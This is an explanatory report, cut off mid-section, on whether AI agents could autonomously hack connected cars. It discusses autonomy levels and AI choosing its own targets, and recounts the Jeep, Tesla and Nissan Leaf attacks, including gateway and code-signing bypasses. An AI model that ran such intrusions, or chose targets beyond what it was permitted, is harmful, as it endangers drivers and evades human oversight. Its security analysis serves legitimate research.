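# Could AI systems hack connected cars and other real-world targets on their own?

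## How connected cars can be attacked, and what it means for AI to do it alone

A cyberattack makes a computer system do something its owner did not allow. People carry out such attacks with software tools, which now include AI models that can write programs, run them and read the results. A connected car, which exchanges data with outside networks, usually over a mobile connection, is a good test example for whether an AI system could carry out a real attack with no human help. In October 2026, *'AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack'* (Thanh Linh, 2026) reported that Japanese carmakers had warned that AI could help hackers find flaws in cars.

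Cars are harder to attack than most targets. Anyone can download and read much of the software that runs the internet, but carmakers keep theirs closed, so an attacker has to get a copy before studying it. Cars also contain a lot of code, about 200 million lines each by 2020, twice as much as in 2015, according to the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments. Somebody must also buy, rent or borrow the physical hardware, and a botched experiment can permanently ruin a part. Errors can also kill people, and the same assessment links attacks on a car's control systems to loss of life.

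### The parts of a connected car

A connected car contains a network of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run functions such as braking and door locks. A typical connected car has hundreds of them, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026). The software built into such a device is called firmware. Many ECUs exchange short messages over a shared internal network, the CAN bus, and by default they accept messages from any device on it. This design was reasonable when nothing outside the car could send messages to the network. Carmakers now divide the wiring into several networks, with a gateway between them that decides which messages may pass. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), voluntary industry guidance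 from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, recommends gateways that let through only messages on an approved list.

Two components handle most of a car's communication with the outside. The infotainment system is the computer behind the car's screen, which runs navigation, media and phone connections. The telematics unit connects the car over the mobile network to the manufacturer's servers, which hold customer accounts and send commands and updates to cars. Owners usually use these servers through a phone app. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 paper from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes how car software has grown from embedded chips into a mixture that includes web and phone apps, cloud services and infotainment. Much of what an attacker might target is therefore outside the car.

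### Three ways in

An attacker can target a car through its wireless links, which include the mobile connection, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the radio signals of a contactless key. The attacker must be nearby to use Bluetooth or the key signal, but might be able to exploit a flaw in the mobile connection from another country.

Physical access means plugging something into the car, for instance at the diagnostic socket that mechanics use, or removing a component and working on it at a bench. It gives an attacker the most freedom, but it scales worst because the attacker has to visit every car. Researchers still often use it to study cars, then look for a wireless route to whatever they found.

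The remaining way in is through the manufacturer's servers. An attacker who breaks into them, or successfully impersonates the owner, can send the car commands that appear legitimate. Wang and colleagues found that the cars they studied connected to an average of about five cloud platforms each, and that these platforms were built to inconsistent standards.

Their data also suggest where the flaws are. Between January 2023 and April 2024 they ran eight contests in China on 48 cars from 19 manufacturers, and added reports that researchers sent in separately. Of 649 confirmed flaws, 37.8% were in cloud platforms and 32.0% in infotainment systems. Only 46 flaws, about 7%, were in the gateway, the driver-assistance systems and the simpler ECUs. A Swedish university study, reported by McRae (2026) in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, similarly found that outside services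 accounted for more than a third of the flaws. These shares partly reflect where people looked, because contestants with about two weeks and a prize to win will try the infotainment and cloud systems before the brakes.

### Why a door is easier than a brake

When an owner unlocks a car from a phone, the app sends a request to the manufacturer's servers, the servers send a command to the car's telematics unit, and the unit passes it to the ECU that controls the locks. An attacker who impersonates the owner can use the same path unchanged to unlock the car, and often to turn on the lights or start the engine.

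Apart from conveniences such as remote parking, manufacturers provide no remote commands for steering, braking or propulsion. To control these functions, a remote attacker has to take over a connected component, get messages past the gateway and then make the brake or steering ECU act on them while the rest of the car keeps sending its own. Even then, the carmaker may have limited what those messages can do. NHTSA gives the example of a workshop function that disables individual brakes. The carmaker could restrict it to low speeds, limit how long it lasts and stop it from disabling all the brakes at once.

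The NIS Cooperation Group considers control systems generally well protected, often with physical fail-safes, but notes that researchers have occasionally reached them through other systems. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes how researchers interfered with a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions through its infotainment system in 2015, which led to a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. Others have since sent commands to cars through manufacturers' servers. Control systems may also be becoming less isolated. The EU assessment observes that carmakers increasingly connect critical functions, including driving, to other systems so that users can control and monitor them remotely.

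So "hackers took control of a car" can mean that someone flashed its headlights or that someone stopped it on a motorway.

### Flaws, exploits and chains

If an apartment building's night porter lets anyone in a courier's jacket into the parcel room, his habit is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. While the management doesn't know about the habit, it is also a zero-day, a vulnerability that is unknown to the maker and has no fix yet. For a car, the maker is the manufacturer or one of its suppliers. Once the management finds out and writes to its porters, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the trick still works in any building where nobody has read the letter.

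An exploit is a working program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In the porter example, the vulnerability is the porter's gullibility, and the exploit is the jacket, an empty box and a line about a late delivery, rehearsed until the porter opens the door every time.

An attack that starts outside a car and ends at its brakes usually needs an exploit chain, which is several exploits used in sequence, each opening the way to the next. In the building example, suppose the caretaker keeps the boiler-room key in the parcel room, and a loose panel in the boiler room opens onto the lift machinery. An intruder could use the jacket to get past the porter into the parcel room, take the key, and reach the lift machinery through the panel. If the caretaker moves the key, the chain breaks, even though the jacket would still fool the porter.

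### The six steps of an attack

An attack that ends with many cars misbehaving on the road has six steps, but not every attacker needs all of them. Someone who only wants to unlock one car can stop early, and someone who comes in through the servers may never touch a car's firmware.

1. Obtain the target's software or access. The attacker needs something to study, such as firmware copied out of a device, a phone app, an account on the servers or a whole car. In the contests that Wang and colleagues ran, the teams received no documentation, but each had legitimate use of a test car and its app. The rented cars cost about $71 a day.
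2. Find a flaw. This takes an understanding of unfamiliar code or hardware, and patience, because most suspicious behaviour turns out to be harmless.
3. Build an exploit. The attacker has to turn the flaw into something that works reliably on a particular version of the software, and generally needs a copy of the target to practise on.
4. Reach a real target. A stranger's car must be within range or online, and its owner has not handed over a password. The contests imitated this step by making teams repeat their attacks on a second car of the same model, to which they had no legitimate access.
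5. Get to the driving controls. This means passing the gateway and whatever limits the carmaker has built in behind it.
6. Repeat across many cars. The cars must share the weakness, and the attacker must move faster than the manufacturer can respond. NHTSA warns that wireless access could spread rapidly to many vehicles. It advises that no credential taken from one car should open another, and that manufacturers prepare to change network rules quickly for a whole fleet.

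Finding a flaw and building an exploit are largely work on code, which suits a language model, but removing a chip from a circuit board is physical work. An AI system that needed the firmware inside that chip would have to get a person to extract it, find a copy online, or choose a route it could carry out entirely over the internet, such as attacking the servers. A result on one step is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a demonstration that begins with the firmware already unpacked skips a step that may have taken a person weeks.

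### Degrees of autonomy

News that AI "hacked" something can refer to attacks that involved very different amounts of human work. In the least autonomous case, a person asks AI how a certain component works, then does everything else. At the next level, a person assigns AI tasks, such as searching a piece of firmware for flaws, and decides what to do with the findings. Beyond that, a person names the target and the goal, and an AI agent does the rest. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, observes the results and chooses its next action. In the most autonomous case, the AI also chooses the target.

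"Autonomous" here means that no human makes a decision between the initial instruction and the result. A person can start an autonomous campaign but must then leave it alone. Calling a system an "agent" does not show that it meets this standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, rates security tools on a scale adapted from self-driving cars, from level 0, where people work without any tools, to level 5, full autonomy. A tool does not reach level 5 if a person can veto its actions, even by reviewing the output afterwards, because that person counts as part of the system. This rule is useful for reading company announcements. However, level 5 also requires the AI to handle every security task in all conditions, which is much more than an attacker needs. A tool that fails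 nine times out of ten would be a poor product for a security department, but it could still be useful to a criminal if failed attempts took little time or money and went unnoticed.

He also points out that, before a run begins, people write the instructions, connect the tools and shape the logic that the AI follows. A run can therefore be autonomous from instruction to result and still depend on months of expert preparation, which affects who could repeat it.

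How much an AI does alone depends partly on its developer's choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability, since a developer can make the same model ask for approval at every turn or not at all. For companies that deploy agents, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate what an agent can do separately from what its operator allows it to do. They would let an agent act more freely where people can reverse its mistakes, as with changes to a code repository, but not when it sends commands to a chemical plant. Commands to a moving car surely call for the same restrictions as those to a chemical plant.

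Inclination, which is separate from both, is what an AI system would actually do, on request or unprompted, with the abilities and permissions it has. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the job. If testers switch the filters off and the model succeeds, they learn about its ability but little about what an ordinary customer could get from it. Whether an AI chooses its own target probably depends more on inclination and permission than on extra skill, because an AI that can run a whole campaign against a company someone names could likely do the same to one it picked.

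### A written plan and an intrusion

A language model can write a plausible plan for attacking a car, but carrying out the attack means dealing with surprises that a plan written in advance can't resolve. The software may be a different version than expected, or the login may expire. A message may get no reply, leaving the attacker unable to tell whether the exploit failed or the car has driven into a tunnel. Each time, the attacker has to work out what happened and decide what to do next.

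The chance of failure also grows with each step an attack requires. If an attack took ten actions in a row and each had a 90% chance of working, the whole sequence would succeed about 35% of the time. An agent that notices a failure and tries something else can succeed much more often, but only if the target allows a second attempt, which a locked account or a dead ECU does not.

Mayoral-Vilches lists planning, scanning and exploiting as separate abilities in his scale, and at level 2 the AI plans while a human carries out the actions. He also says the makers of one AI hacking tool had to build separate programs to check that the flaws it reported were real. Reports from human experts also need checking. Wang and colleagues received 890 reports, most of them from contest teams in which over 85% of the members had more than three years' experience with connected cars, and confirmed 649 after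 testing them on real vehicles. Some of the rest were duplicates or off topic, so not all of them were errors. Running the contests, checking the reports and analysing the flaws took 98 person-months.

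## The university experiments of 2010 and 2011 and the 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack

Research into attacks on whole cars largely began with *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, which Karl Koscher and ten colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego presented in May 2010. They connected to a car's internal network and worked out which messages controlled which parts. They could then change the speedometer reading, kill the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. In the group's 2011 follow-up, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues summarised the 2010 work as showing that an attacker on the network could override every computer-controlled system in the car.

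Critics replied that anyone who could plug a device into a car could also cut its brake lines. The researchers thought this was fair, since they had reached the driving controls only by assuming physical access to the car. For the second study, they looked for ways to hack a car without touching it.

### Six ways in from outside

The second study used a moderately priced sedan with fewer than 30 ECUs. The manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of these cars that year, and the team had two. They copied the firmware out of the ECUs, mostly over the car's own network, and searched it for flaws with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into human-readable instructions. They then took ECUs out of the car and tested the flaws on a bench.

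They found several ways in. The ratings of effort and reach in this table are their own.

| Route | What the attack required | Effort to develop | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc with a false software update | Someone inserts the disc and doesn't cancel the update | Medium | Small |
| Disc with a doctored song | Someone plays the song | Medium to high | Medium |
| Mechanics' diagnostic tool | The attacker gets onto the garage's network | Low | Small, or self-spreading if the attacker infects the tool |
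| Bluetooth, through a phone | The driver's phone carries a malicious app | Low to medium | Large |
| Bluetooth, directly | The attacker stays near the running car, often for hours | Low to medium | Small |
| Mobile network | The attacker telephones the car | Medium to high | Large |

Every route gave the researchers control of the whole car. The sedan had more than one CAN bus, but a few ECUs were connected to several of them, and an attacker on one bus could reprogram those ECUs and use them to reach the others. Industry experts told the researchers that the manufacturer had separated the networks mostly for bandwidth and ease of integration, rather than for security as they had assumed. Getting from the CD player to the brakes was comparatively easy in this car, and most of the new work went into gaining initial access.

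The mobile route was the hardest. For important functions such as crash alerts, the telematics unit sent data as sound over an ordinary voice call, because voice coverage extended further than data coverage. Checkoway and colleagues had to reconstruct this signalling system from recordings and the unit's code. They count this among the most demanding parts of the project because it took signal-processing skills that people who analyse software don't usually have. They then found a flaw in how the unit checked callers that would let an impostor through after an average of about 128 calls. In one demonstration, they dialled the car from an office phone and played the attack into the receiver from an iPod.

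Once they had broken into a car, they could keep controlling it over the internet. They sent one command to their two cars, more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded. For safety, the command only sounded a chime. They also recorded conversations through the cabin microphone, and made the car unlock itself and start so that an accomplice could drive it without a key. By 2011, people had therefore taken five of the six steps and had tried the sixth, repeating the attack across many cars, on two cars they owned.

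Nearly all the flaws lay where code from one organisation met code from another. Carmakers bought finished components from suppliers, often without access to the source code. Each supplier could test its own part against the specification, but the carmaker had trouble testing how the parts behaved together. An attacker who extracts the firmware can examine these interfaces directly, perhaps more thoroughly than the carmaker's engineers could.

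The researchers reported their results to industry and government. According to the *FAQ* of CAESS, the two universities' joint centre, they had prepared an earlier version of the second paper for a National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration. They didn't name the car in either paper or give enough detail for others to repeat the attacks. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who took up the work next, believed the car was a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu.

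### A year of learning the messages

Miller was a security researcher at Twitter, and Valasek worked for the security company IOActive. In 2012 they received a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build tools that would make car research easier for newcomers. They took it as settled that an attacker could get in remotely, and studied what the attacker could do next. *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes their experiments on a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, using a computer plugged into the car. They had made the experiments public in 2013.

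They spent a year working out which messages to send to these two cars. Unlike the university team, they could also turn the steering wheel. Newer cars could park themselves or correct a drift out of the lane, so the steering ECU had to accept commands from the network, and it also accepted false ones. The pair published the messages and their tools. Toyota replied that its concern was wireless attacks from outside the car, and that it believed its systems were "robust and secure" against them.

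Miller and Valasek wanted to test that kind of claim, and began by comparing the designs of many models to find a suitable car. *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) considered how many entry points each car had, how hard it would be to send messages from those points to the safety-critical ECUs, and what those ECUs could physically do. Valasek (2014) stressed that they had not examined the cars themselves. All their information came from manufacturers' websites for mechanics.

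The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three vehicles that stood out in the survey. It had many wireless connections, a simple internal network and plenty of driver-assistance features, and Miller and Valasek could afford one. Its infotainment system also connected to both of its CAN buses, one of which carried messages for the engine, brakes and steering. Their later work was therefore on a car they had picked because it looked weak. The survey also shows that experts could choose a good target just by reading.

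### Getting into the Jeep

Valasek and Miller (2015) describe a simple first flaw in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. A service inside the infotainment system carried out commands from anyone who could connect to it, without requiring a password. At their conference talk, they needed just four lines of code to use it, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*.

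At first they could connect only through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. This was already a remote attack on an unmodified car, but a limited one. The hotspot had a range of about 32 metres, and the pair assumed that few owners subscribed to it because it cost $34.99 a month.

They then noticed that the same service was listening on the mobile connection. They expected the Jeep's mobile carrier, Sprint, to stop one customer's device from contacting another's, so they looked for a way around the carrier's masts. They bought femtocells, which are miniature masts for homes with poor reception, on eBay. The method worked, but the attacker still had to be fairly close to the car.

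The femtocells were unnecessary because Sprint didn't block the traffic, and any device on its network could contact any other, anywhere in the country. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, connected to the Jeep in St. Louis. Over that connection, the pair could control the radio, air conditioning and screen, and locate the car, but they could not yet operate the driving controls.

### From the screen to the brakes

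The infotainment system had two processors. The researchers had taken over the one that ran the screen and the internet connection, but it couldn't put messages on the CAN bus. A second chip in the same unit acted as a gateway to the bus, and the main processor could only make it send messages from a fixed list. To steer or brake the car, the researchers needed the second chip to send any message they chose.

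They decided to replace the chip's firmware with their own version. The main processor could already update the chip, and the chip would accept their version because it lacked code signing, which checks that an update comes from the manufacturer. They still had to understand the existing firmware well enough to add a function without breaking the rest.

Working that out took them several weeks. The firmware was machine code, without the names and comments its programmers would have seen. They had to find where each function began, use the chip's data sheet to match addresses in the code to parts of the chip, and trace how a message travelled from one processor to the other and onto the bus. They automated some of this work. They also say they were lucky that their disassembler already supported this type of chip.

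The normal update procedure required a USB stick in the car, and the restart that began an update also cut off the remote attacker. The researchers had to get the car to complete the update unattended and come back online. Their version took about 25 seconds, during which the driver might notice the system restarting. A mistake at this point could permanently ruin the infotainment unit.

Miller broke the system with such mistakes several times during the research and took the Jeep, which was his own, to a Chrysler dealer. According to eWeek, he told the staff, "I don't know, the screen just went all black."

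Getting from control of the car's screen to control of the car itself was the slow part. The pair reported the exposed service to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, the reprogramming of the second chip in March 2015, and the nationwide mobile access in May.

### What they could do at what speed

In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack on Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, who had agreed to drive the Jeep on a highway outside St. Louis without knowing exactly what would happen. *Wired Jeep hack* (Hackett, 2015) reports that the pair turned up the radio and air conditioning from a couch miles away, then cut the transmission. PBS News Hour reports that they killed the engine. Hackett's version fits the technical paper better, because the paper's method for stopping the engine worked only at low speed.

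The pair could disable the Jeep's brakes only when the car was moving slowly, because their method relied on a diagnostic function. A car's network carries ordinary messages, which ECUs exchange all the time, and diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for tests. Diagnostic messages are more powerful, but most ECUs ignore them when the car is going faster than about 5 to 10 miles an hour.

Ordinary messages had no such limit, but the Jeep's own ECUs kept sending real messages that conflicted with the false ones. Valasek and Miller could make the Prius brake by sending it false braking messages, but the Jeep's brake ECU detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention altogether. To turn the Jeep's steering wheel, they first had to stop the ECU that normally sent the parking commands, and they could do that only at low speed.

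The 2015 attack reached the Jeep's driving controls from hundreds of miles away, but gave only partial control of them on a highway. Miller and Valasek had not tried very hard to get more. After spending a year on the Ford and the Toyota, they were reluctant to repeat that work for the Jeep, so they chose a few actions to demonstrate the attack.

### From one Jeep to 1.4 million vehicles

The flaw was in an infotainment system that Fiat Chrysler used in many models. The pair scanned the mobile network and found Jeeps, Dodges, Rams and Chryslers from the 2013 to 2015 model years that appeared vulnerable. They didn't break into any of them, so they couldn't be certain the attack would have worked on each one.

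They estimated the total with a method ecologists use to count animals. When an ecologist nets fish from a lake twice, fewer repeat catches suggest a larger population. The pair's scan found 2,695 vehicles and only 21 repeats. Their formula gave 2,694² ÷ 19, or about 382,000 vehicles, with a standard deviation of about 89,000, and so a range of 292,000 to 471,000.

On 24 July 2015, three days after *Wired* published its story, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million potentially vulnerable vehicles, which suggests that the estimate was far too low. The formula works best when every vehicle is equally likely to appear in each scan, and the authors acknowledge that their scan didn't quite fit its assumptions. A car was open to attack only when it was switched on, so the scan could easily have missed one that spent the day in a garage.

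Fiat Chrysler had released a software fix on 16 July, nine months after the first report and about two months after the pair told the company about the mobile route. Sprint blocked the relevant traffic on the day of the recall. The block protected even cars without the fix from distant attackers. An attacker would then have needed to be within range of the car's Wi-Fi or a femtocell.

Valasek and Miller point out that one infected car could have searched for others and infected them without any driver doing anything. They didn't build such a program, and begged their readers not to. Finding a chosen victim would have been slower than spreading at random. They thought a search might need up to a few hundred devices working at once because the network was slow. They showed how the sixth step could happen, but carried out the full attack only on Miller's Jeep.

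### Steering at speed

Miller and Valasek, who by then worked for Uber, returned to the same Jeep in 2016 to get past the speed limits on their earlier attack. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, reports that they sent false messages that overrode the correct ones. According to the longer version of the story that NDTV carried, they could now make the Jeep turn sharply while it was speeding down a country road, accelerate by itself or brake hard.

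NDTV reports that Miller and Valasek could slam on the brakes "remotely", but SecurityWeek reports that the new attacks required physical access to the car. In a statement printed in full in Techaeris' *If car hacking is in our future, it could be very bad* (2016), Fiat Chrysler also said that the pair appeared to have found no new remote way in. The software fix and Sprint's block had closed the old one. Miller and Valasek had broken into a car from across the country one year and controlled the steering at speed the next, but they had not demonstrated the two together.

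In their own summary of the talk, *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks* (InfoconDB, 2016), they wrote that an attacker might easily change the speedometer of a moving car but be unable to turn the wheel or disable the brakes unless conditions such as a low speed were met. Safety-critical systems often resisted false messages, and the two researchers, who already knew this car well, needed another round of research to overcome that resistance.

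### Reading code and working in the garage

Much of the skilled work on the Jeep was reading and reasoning. The pair chose the car using information from mechanics' websites, and they spent most of the several weeks on the second chip studying its firmware on a computer. An AI model with the same files could attempt the firmware study without access to a car.

But Miller and Valasek had to obtain the files, and they kept alternating between desk work and physical work. For example, many messages on the Jeep's network ended in a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message so that the receiving ECU can detect errors. An attacker has to know the formula to write new messages. On other cars, Miller and Valasek had worked it out from a few examples, but the Jeep's formula was unlike any they had seen, and they could find it only in the firmware of an ECU.

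They had already bought the diagnostic equipment that Chrysler's mechanics used, which cost more than $6,700 plus $1,800 a year for a subscription. Its laptop held copies of ECU firmware, but they didn't know which file was which. They updated two of the Jeep's ECUs, recorded the traffic and compared it with the files, which led them to the parking-assist unit's firmware. To read it they needed to know what processor it ran on, so they bought a parking-assist unit, opened it and looked at the markings on the chip. They were then able to find the formula in the code.

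None of these physical tasks was especially difficult, but an AI system would have needed somebody to do them.

The pair also needed the car for testing. They sent contradictory messages to the Jeep's brake ECU to learn how it handled them. In principle they could have predicted its reaction from its firmware, but they would have had to obtain and analyse that too, and then rely on their analysis in a car moving at 60 miles an hour. During one steering test the Jeep went into a ditch and needed a tow truck.

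The university team's basic equipment was cheap, consisting of laptops, an audio card, an adapter for the CAN bus and sometimes a radio. But they had to buy several spare copies of some ECUs because failed experiments ruined them, and they went through numerous CD players before one of their attacks worked. When they couldn't extract firmware over the car's network, they unsoldered chips from circuit boards, which they found "quite painful". They also had to write some of their own analysis tools, the kind of work that language models have since become good at.

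The Jeep attack is a benchmark for the work needed to hack one car. It took two experts at least nine months, from their first report to the company in October 2014 to the demonstration in July 2015. They already had a year's practice on the Ford and the Toyota, and they describe their 2015 paper as the culmination of three years of research. Besides the Jeep, they needed several thousand dollars' worth of equipment. Both had employers during this time, and the dates don't show how many hours they worked. The nine months also include false starts, such as the femtocells and the codes for unlocking ECUs, which they recovered from the mechanics' software but never needed. Somebody who repeated the attack from their paper could have avoided these and would have needed far less time.

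### Miller on how hard it is

Miller (2019) looked back on the attack more than three years later, while working on the security of self-driving cars at Cruise. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, he thinks that code signing on the second chip would probably have stopped him and Valasek. It would have made the rest of the attack so much harder that he doubts they would have gone beyond showing that they could take over the infotainment system.

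The researchers had chosen the Jeep for its weakness, so we can't infer from the attack how long a better-protected car would have taken them. Miller's remark is also about what two people were willing to do. Another attacker might have more patience or money, and an AI system wouldn't get bored as a researcher with a day job might. But patience alone may not be enough to get past a chip that checks signatures properly. The attacker would need to find a flaw in the check, obtain the manufacturer's signing key or find a way to avoid the check.

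Miller was most disappointed that so few people had followed him and Valasek. They had released more than 300 pages of papers and all their tools, but he could name only one group, Keen Security Lab in China, that had produced similar work. He attributed this partly to the high barrier to entry. His count of published work could understate how many people had the skill, because companies that test cars privately may not publish what they find. By 2023, Wang and colleagues could fill whole teams in their contests in China with people who had years of experience with connected cars.

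Miller thought carmakers could protect their vehicles with methods that companies already used on their office networks, such as checking code, separating networks and watching for unusual activity. The Jeep did no such monitoring. During their research, he and Valasek attacked it successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its ECUs tens of times, and it never reported a problem to Chrysler.

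## Attacks on cars in laboratories and contests since 2016

Keen Security Lab, which belongs to the Chinese technology company Tencent, was the only group Miller could name that had produced work like his and Valasek's. In September 2016, after several months of research, the lab remotely took control of a Tesla Model S, both while it was parked and while it was moving. According to the lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016), the car was unmodified and ran Tesla's latest software, and the attack also worked on other versions of the Model S.

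### Three attacks on Teslas

Nie, Liu and Du (*Free-Fall*, 2017) first found a way to break into the web browser on the car's screen, then looked for a way to get a car to load their web page. Tesla's garages and charging stations offered a Wi-Fi hotspot that many customers' cars remembered and rejoined automatically, so the team imitated it.

The car's software was out of date. One of the two browser flaws used in the attack dated from 2011, and the flaw that gave Nie and colleagues full control of the infotainment system dated from 2013. They were shocked to find the 2013 flaw still in the car. They still had trouble building a reliable exploit, because they had no copy of the browser program to study and no way to watch it run.

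The researchers moved from the infotainment system to the gateway. It required a fixed password, which they found in the gateway's firmware. They could then replace that firmware, because the gateway checked new versions only with a checksum, which they could recalculate for their own version.

With their own firmware on the gateway, the team could send any message to any of the car's CAN buses, whether or not the car was moving, and could block other messages. Some of the Tesla's ECUs blocked certain actions at speed, such as opening the trunk, but they got the speed reading from the gateway, and the altered gateway could withhold it. According to SiliconANGLE, most of what the team demonstrated was annoying, but they also activated the brakes while the car was moving.

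Tesla sent its cars a fix over the air within 10 days of receiving the report. According to The Next Web (2016), Tesla told Reuters that the attack worked only when someone was using the browser and the car was in range of a malicious hotspot. Nie and colleagues believed it could also work over the mobile connection if the driver ended up on a malicious page, for instance by mistyping an address.

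Tesla also introduced code signing, which Miller thought would probably have stopped him and Valasek. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) describes a second complete attack, which used several new zero-days and bypassed the code signing. The team made a Model X put on a light show to demonstrate that they could control several ECUs at once. Tesla fixed the flaws in July 2017, about ten months after it had introduced code signing.

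Keen Security Lab presented a third remote attack a year later. *Over The Air* (2018) reports that the researchers again got past the code signing, although Tesla's browser was newer by then, and reached the gateway, the ECU for body functions and the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They were professionals who knew Teslas better each year, so a newcomer might have needed far longer than ten months to get around the signing.

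### The Nissan Leaf

PCAutomotive, a security-testing company, met more obstacles in a Nissan Leaf built in 2020. *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes how the company's researchers built a test bench. They bought several components on eBay, but the Leaf's components check one another's identity, so the researchers went to a scrapyard in Budapest for more parts and wiring. They also had to get past an anti-theft lock before the infotainment system would work properly.

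The team broke in over Bluetooth. The infotainment system accepted new devices only while a particular menu was open on the screen, but it then paired without asking the driver to confirm. Researchers often rate an attack by how many clicks it needs from the victim, and the team rated this one at about half a click. They then used a flaw in the Bluetooth software to take over the system.

The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range only for this first break-in. To keep their access after a restart, the team altered the system using a known flaw in the processor's start-up checks, which another security company, Quarkslab, had found. From then on, they could control the infotainment system over the internet through the car's telematics unit.

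As in the Jeep, a second chip sat between the infotainment system's main processor and the CAN bus, and it would send only approved messages for the main processor. Unlike the Jeep's chip, this one checked its firmware for the manufacturer's signature when it received new firmware and each time it started. The researchers left the signed firmware in place, searched it for mistakes, and found one in how it handled requests from the main processor. They used that mistake to run their own code on the chip and send whatever messages they liked.

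The Leaf also had a gateway that filtered messages, but it let diagnostic messages pass from the infotainment network to the car's other networks. To learn what each message did, the researchers bought Nissan's diagnostic equipment and recorded its traffic, much as Miller and Valasek had done with Chrysler's.

Evdokimov and Motspan list commands for the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel. They list none for the brakes or accelerator, so TechSpot's headline, *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely*, is overstated. The Drive's *Watch Hackers Terrorize a Nissan Leaf Including Its Steering Over the Web* describes the demonstration, in which one researcher sat at a laptop while two others rode in the car. He tracked the car's location, recorded their conversation and played it back through the car's speakers. Then he sounded the horn, folded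 the mirrors and yanked the steering wheel.

The steering command worked while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). Evdokimov and Motspan don't say how fast the car was going, which would be worth knowing because in 2015 the Jeep's steering could be turned remotely only at low speed.

TechSpot considered the danger fairly low, because the attack was limited to the 2020 Leaf and an attacker who can't see the car can do little except cause random harm. Random interference with the steering is still serious, and the researchers warned that other devices with the same Bluetooth software might be vulnerable. A better reason for calm is that the attack is hard to repeat across many cars, because somebody has to get close to each one once, while its driver has the right menu open.

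The researchers sent Nissan their report in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the flaws the following January. In September 2024 the researchers contacted Bosch, whose software ran on the infotainment system. Bosch replied that it had heard nothing about the flaws from Nissan. The 2011 university team had found most of its flaws where one company's code met another's, and thirteen years later a report about such flaws had not passed from the carmaker to its supplier.

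### Getting from the screen to the steering

Since the Jeep attack, signed firmware has blocked the most convenient way to reach the driving controls, which was to install new firmware on the component that guarded the CAN bus. The Leaf researchers needed another flaw, which they could find only by obtaining and reading the chip's firmware. Signing does not stop attackers from exploiting mistakes in firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

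How well a gateway protects a car depends on which messages it lets through. A strict gateway would have discarded the Leaf researchers' diagnostic messages, however they were sent, and PCAutomotive reported the loose filtering to Nissan as a separate vulnerability. Carmakers have a reason to let diagnostic messages through, because mechanics need them to reach nearly every ECU. But a mechanic's tool plugs into its own socket, and the infotainment system seldom needs the same access.

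With message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code for each message, and the receiving ECU ignores any message whose code is wrong. An ordinary checksum doesn't use a secret key. Authentication would stop an attacker who only had access to the wiring. It gives much less protection against one who has taken over an ECU that holds a valid key, and it can't restore a message that a hijacked gateway has blocked.

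Together these barriers make the exploit chain longer, but three cars can't show how much longer it is on a typical model. A team that spent a year on a well-protected car and found no way in would probably not give a conference talk about it.

Newer networks won't necessarily be safer. CAN XL, a new version of the CAN bus, carries larger messages at higher speeds, and carmakers are expected to use it for driver-assistance systems. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in the standards for these networks. It also reports that the core rules for sending messages and handling errors kept every known weakness of the older versions.

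An attacker who controls one computer on a CAN XL network could intercept and replace messages, take a chosen electronic control unit offline, or send different information to different systems. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on the older CAN bus. Researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial CAN XL hardware, using a test bench that imitated a car's network.

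The attacker must already be inside the car's network, so the study covers only what happens after a break-in like the one on the Leaf. Few production cars use CAN XL yet. Saman Zonouz, one of the researchers, argued that fixing a standard now is much easier than fixing it once it is in the hardware of millions of cars. The team proposed changes to the rules and recommended message authentication, and one of the hardware makers has released a fix.

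### A contest with a deadline

Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo, gives researchers a list of targets and a set date, whereas Keen and PCAutomotive could choose their own cars and work at their own pace. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys security flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers, has run the contest with the car-security company VicOne since January 2024.

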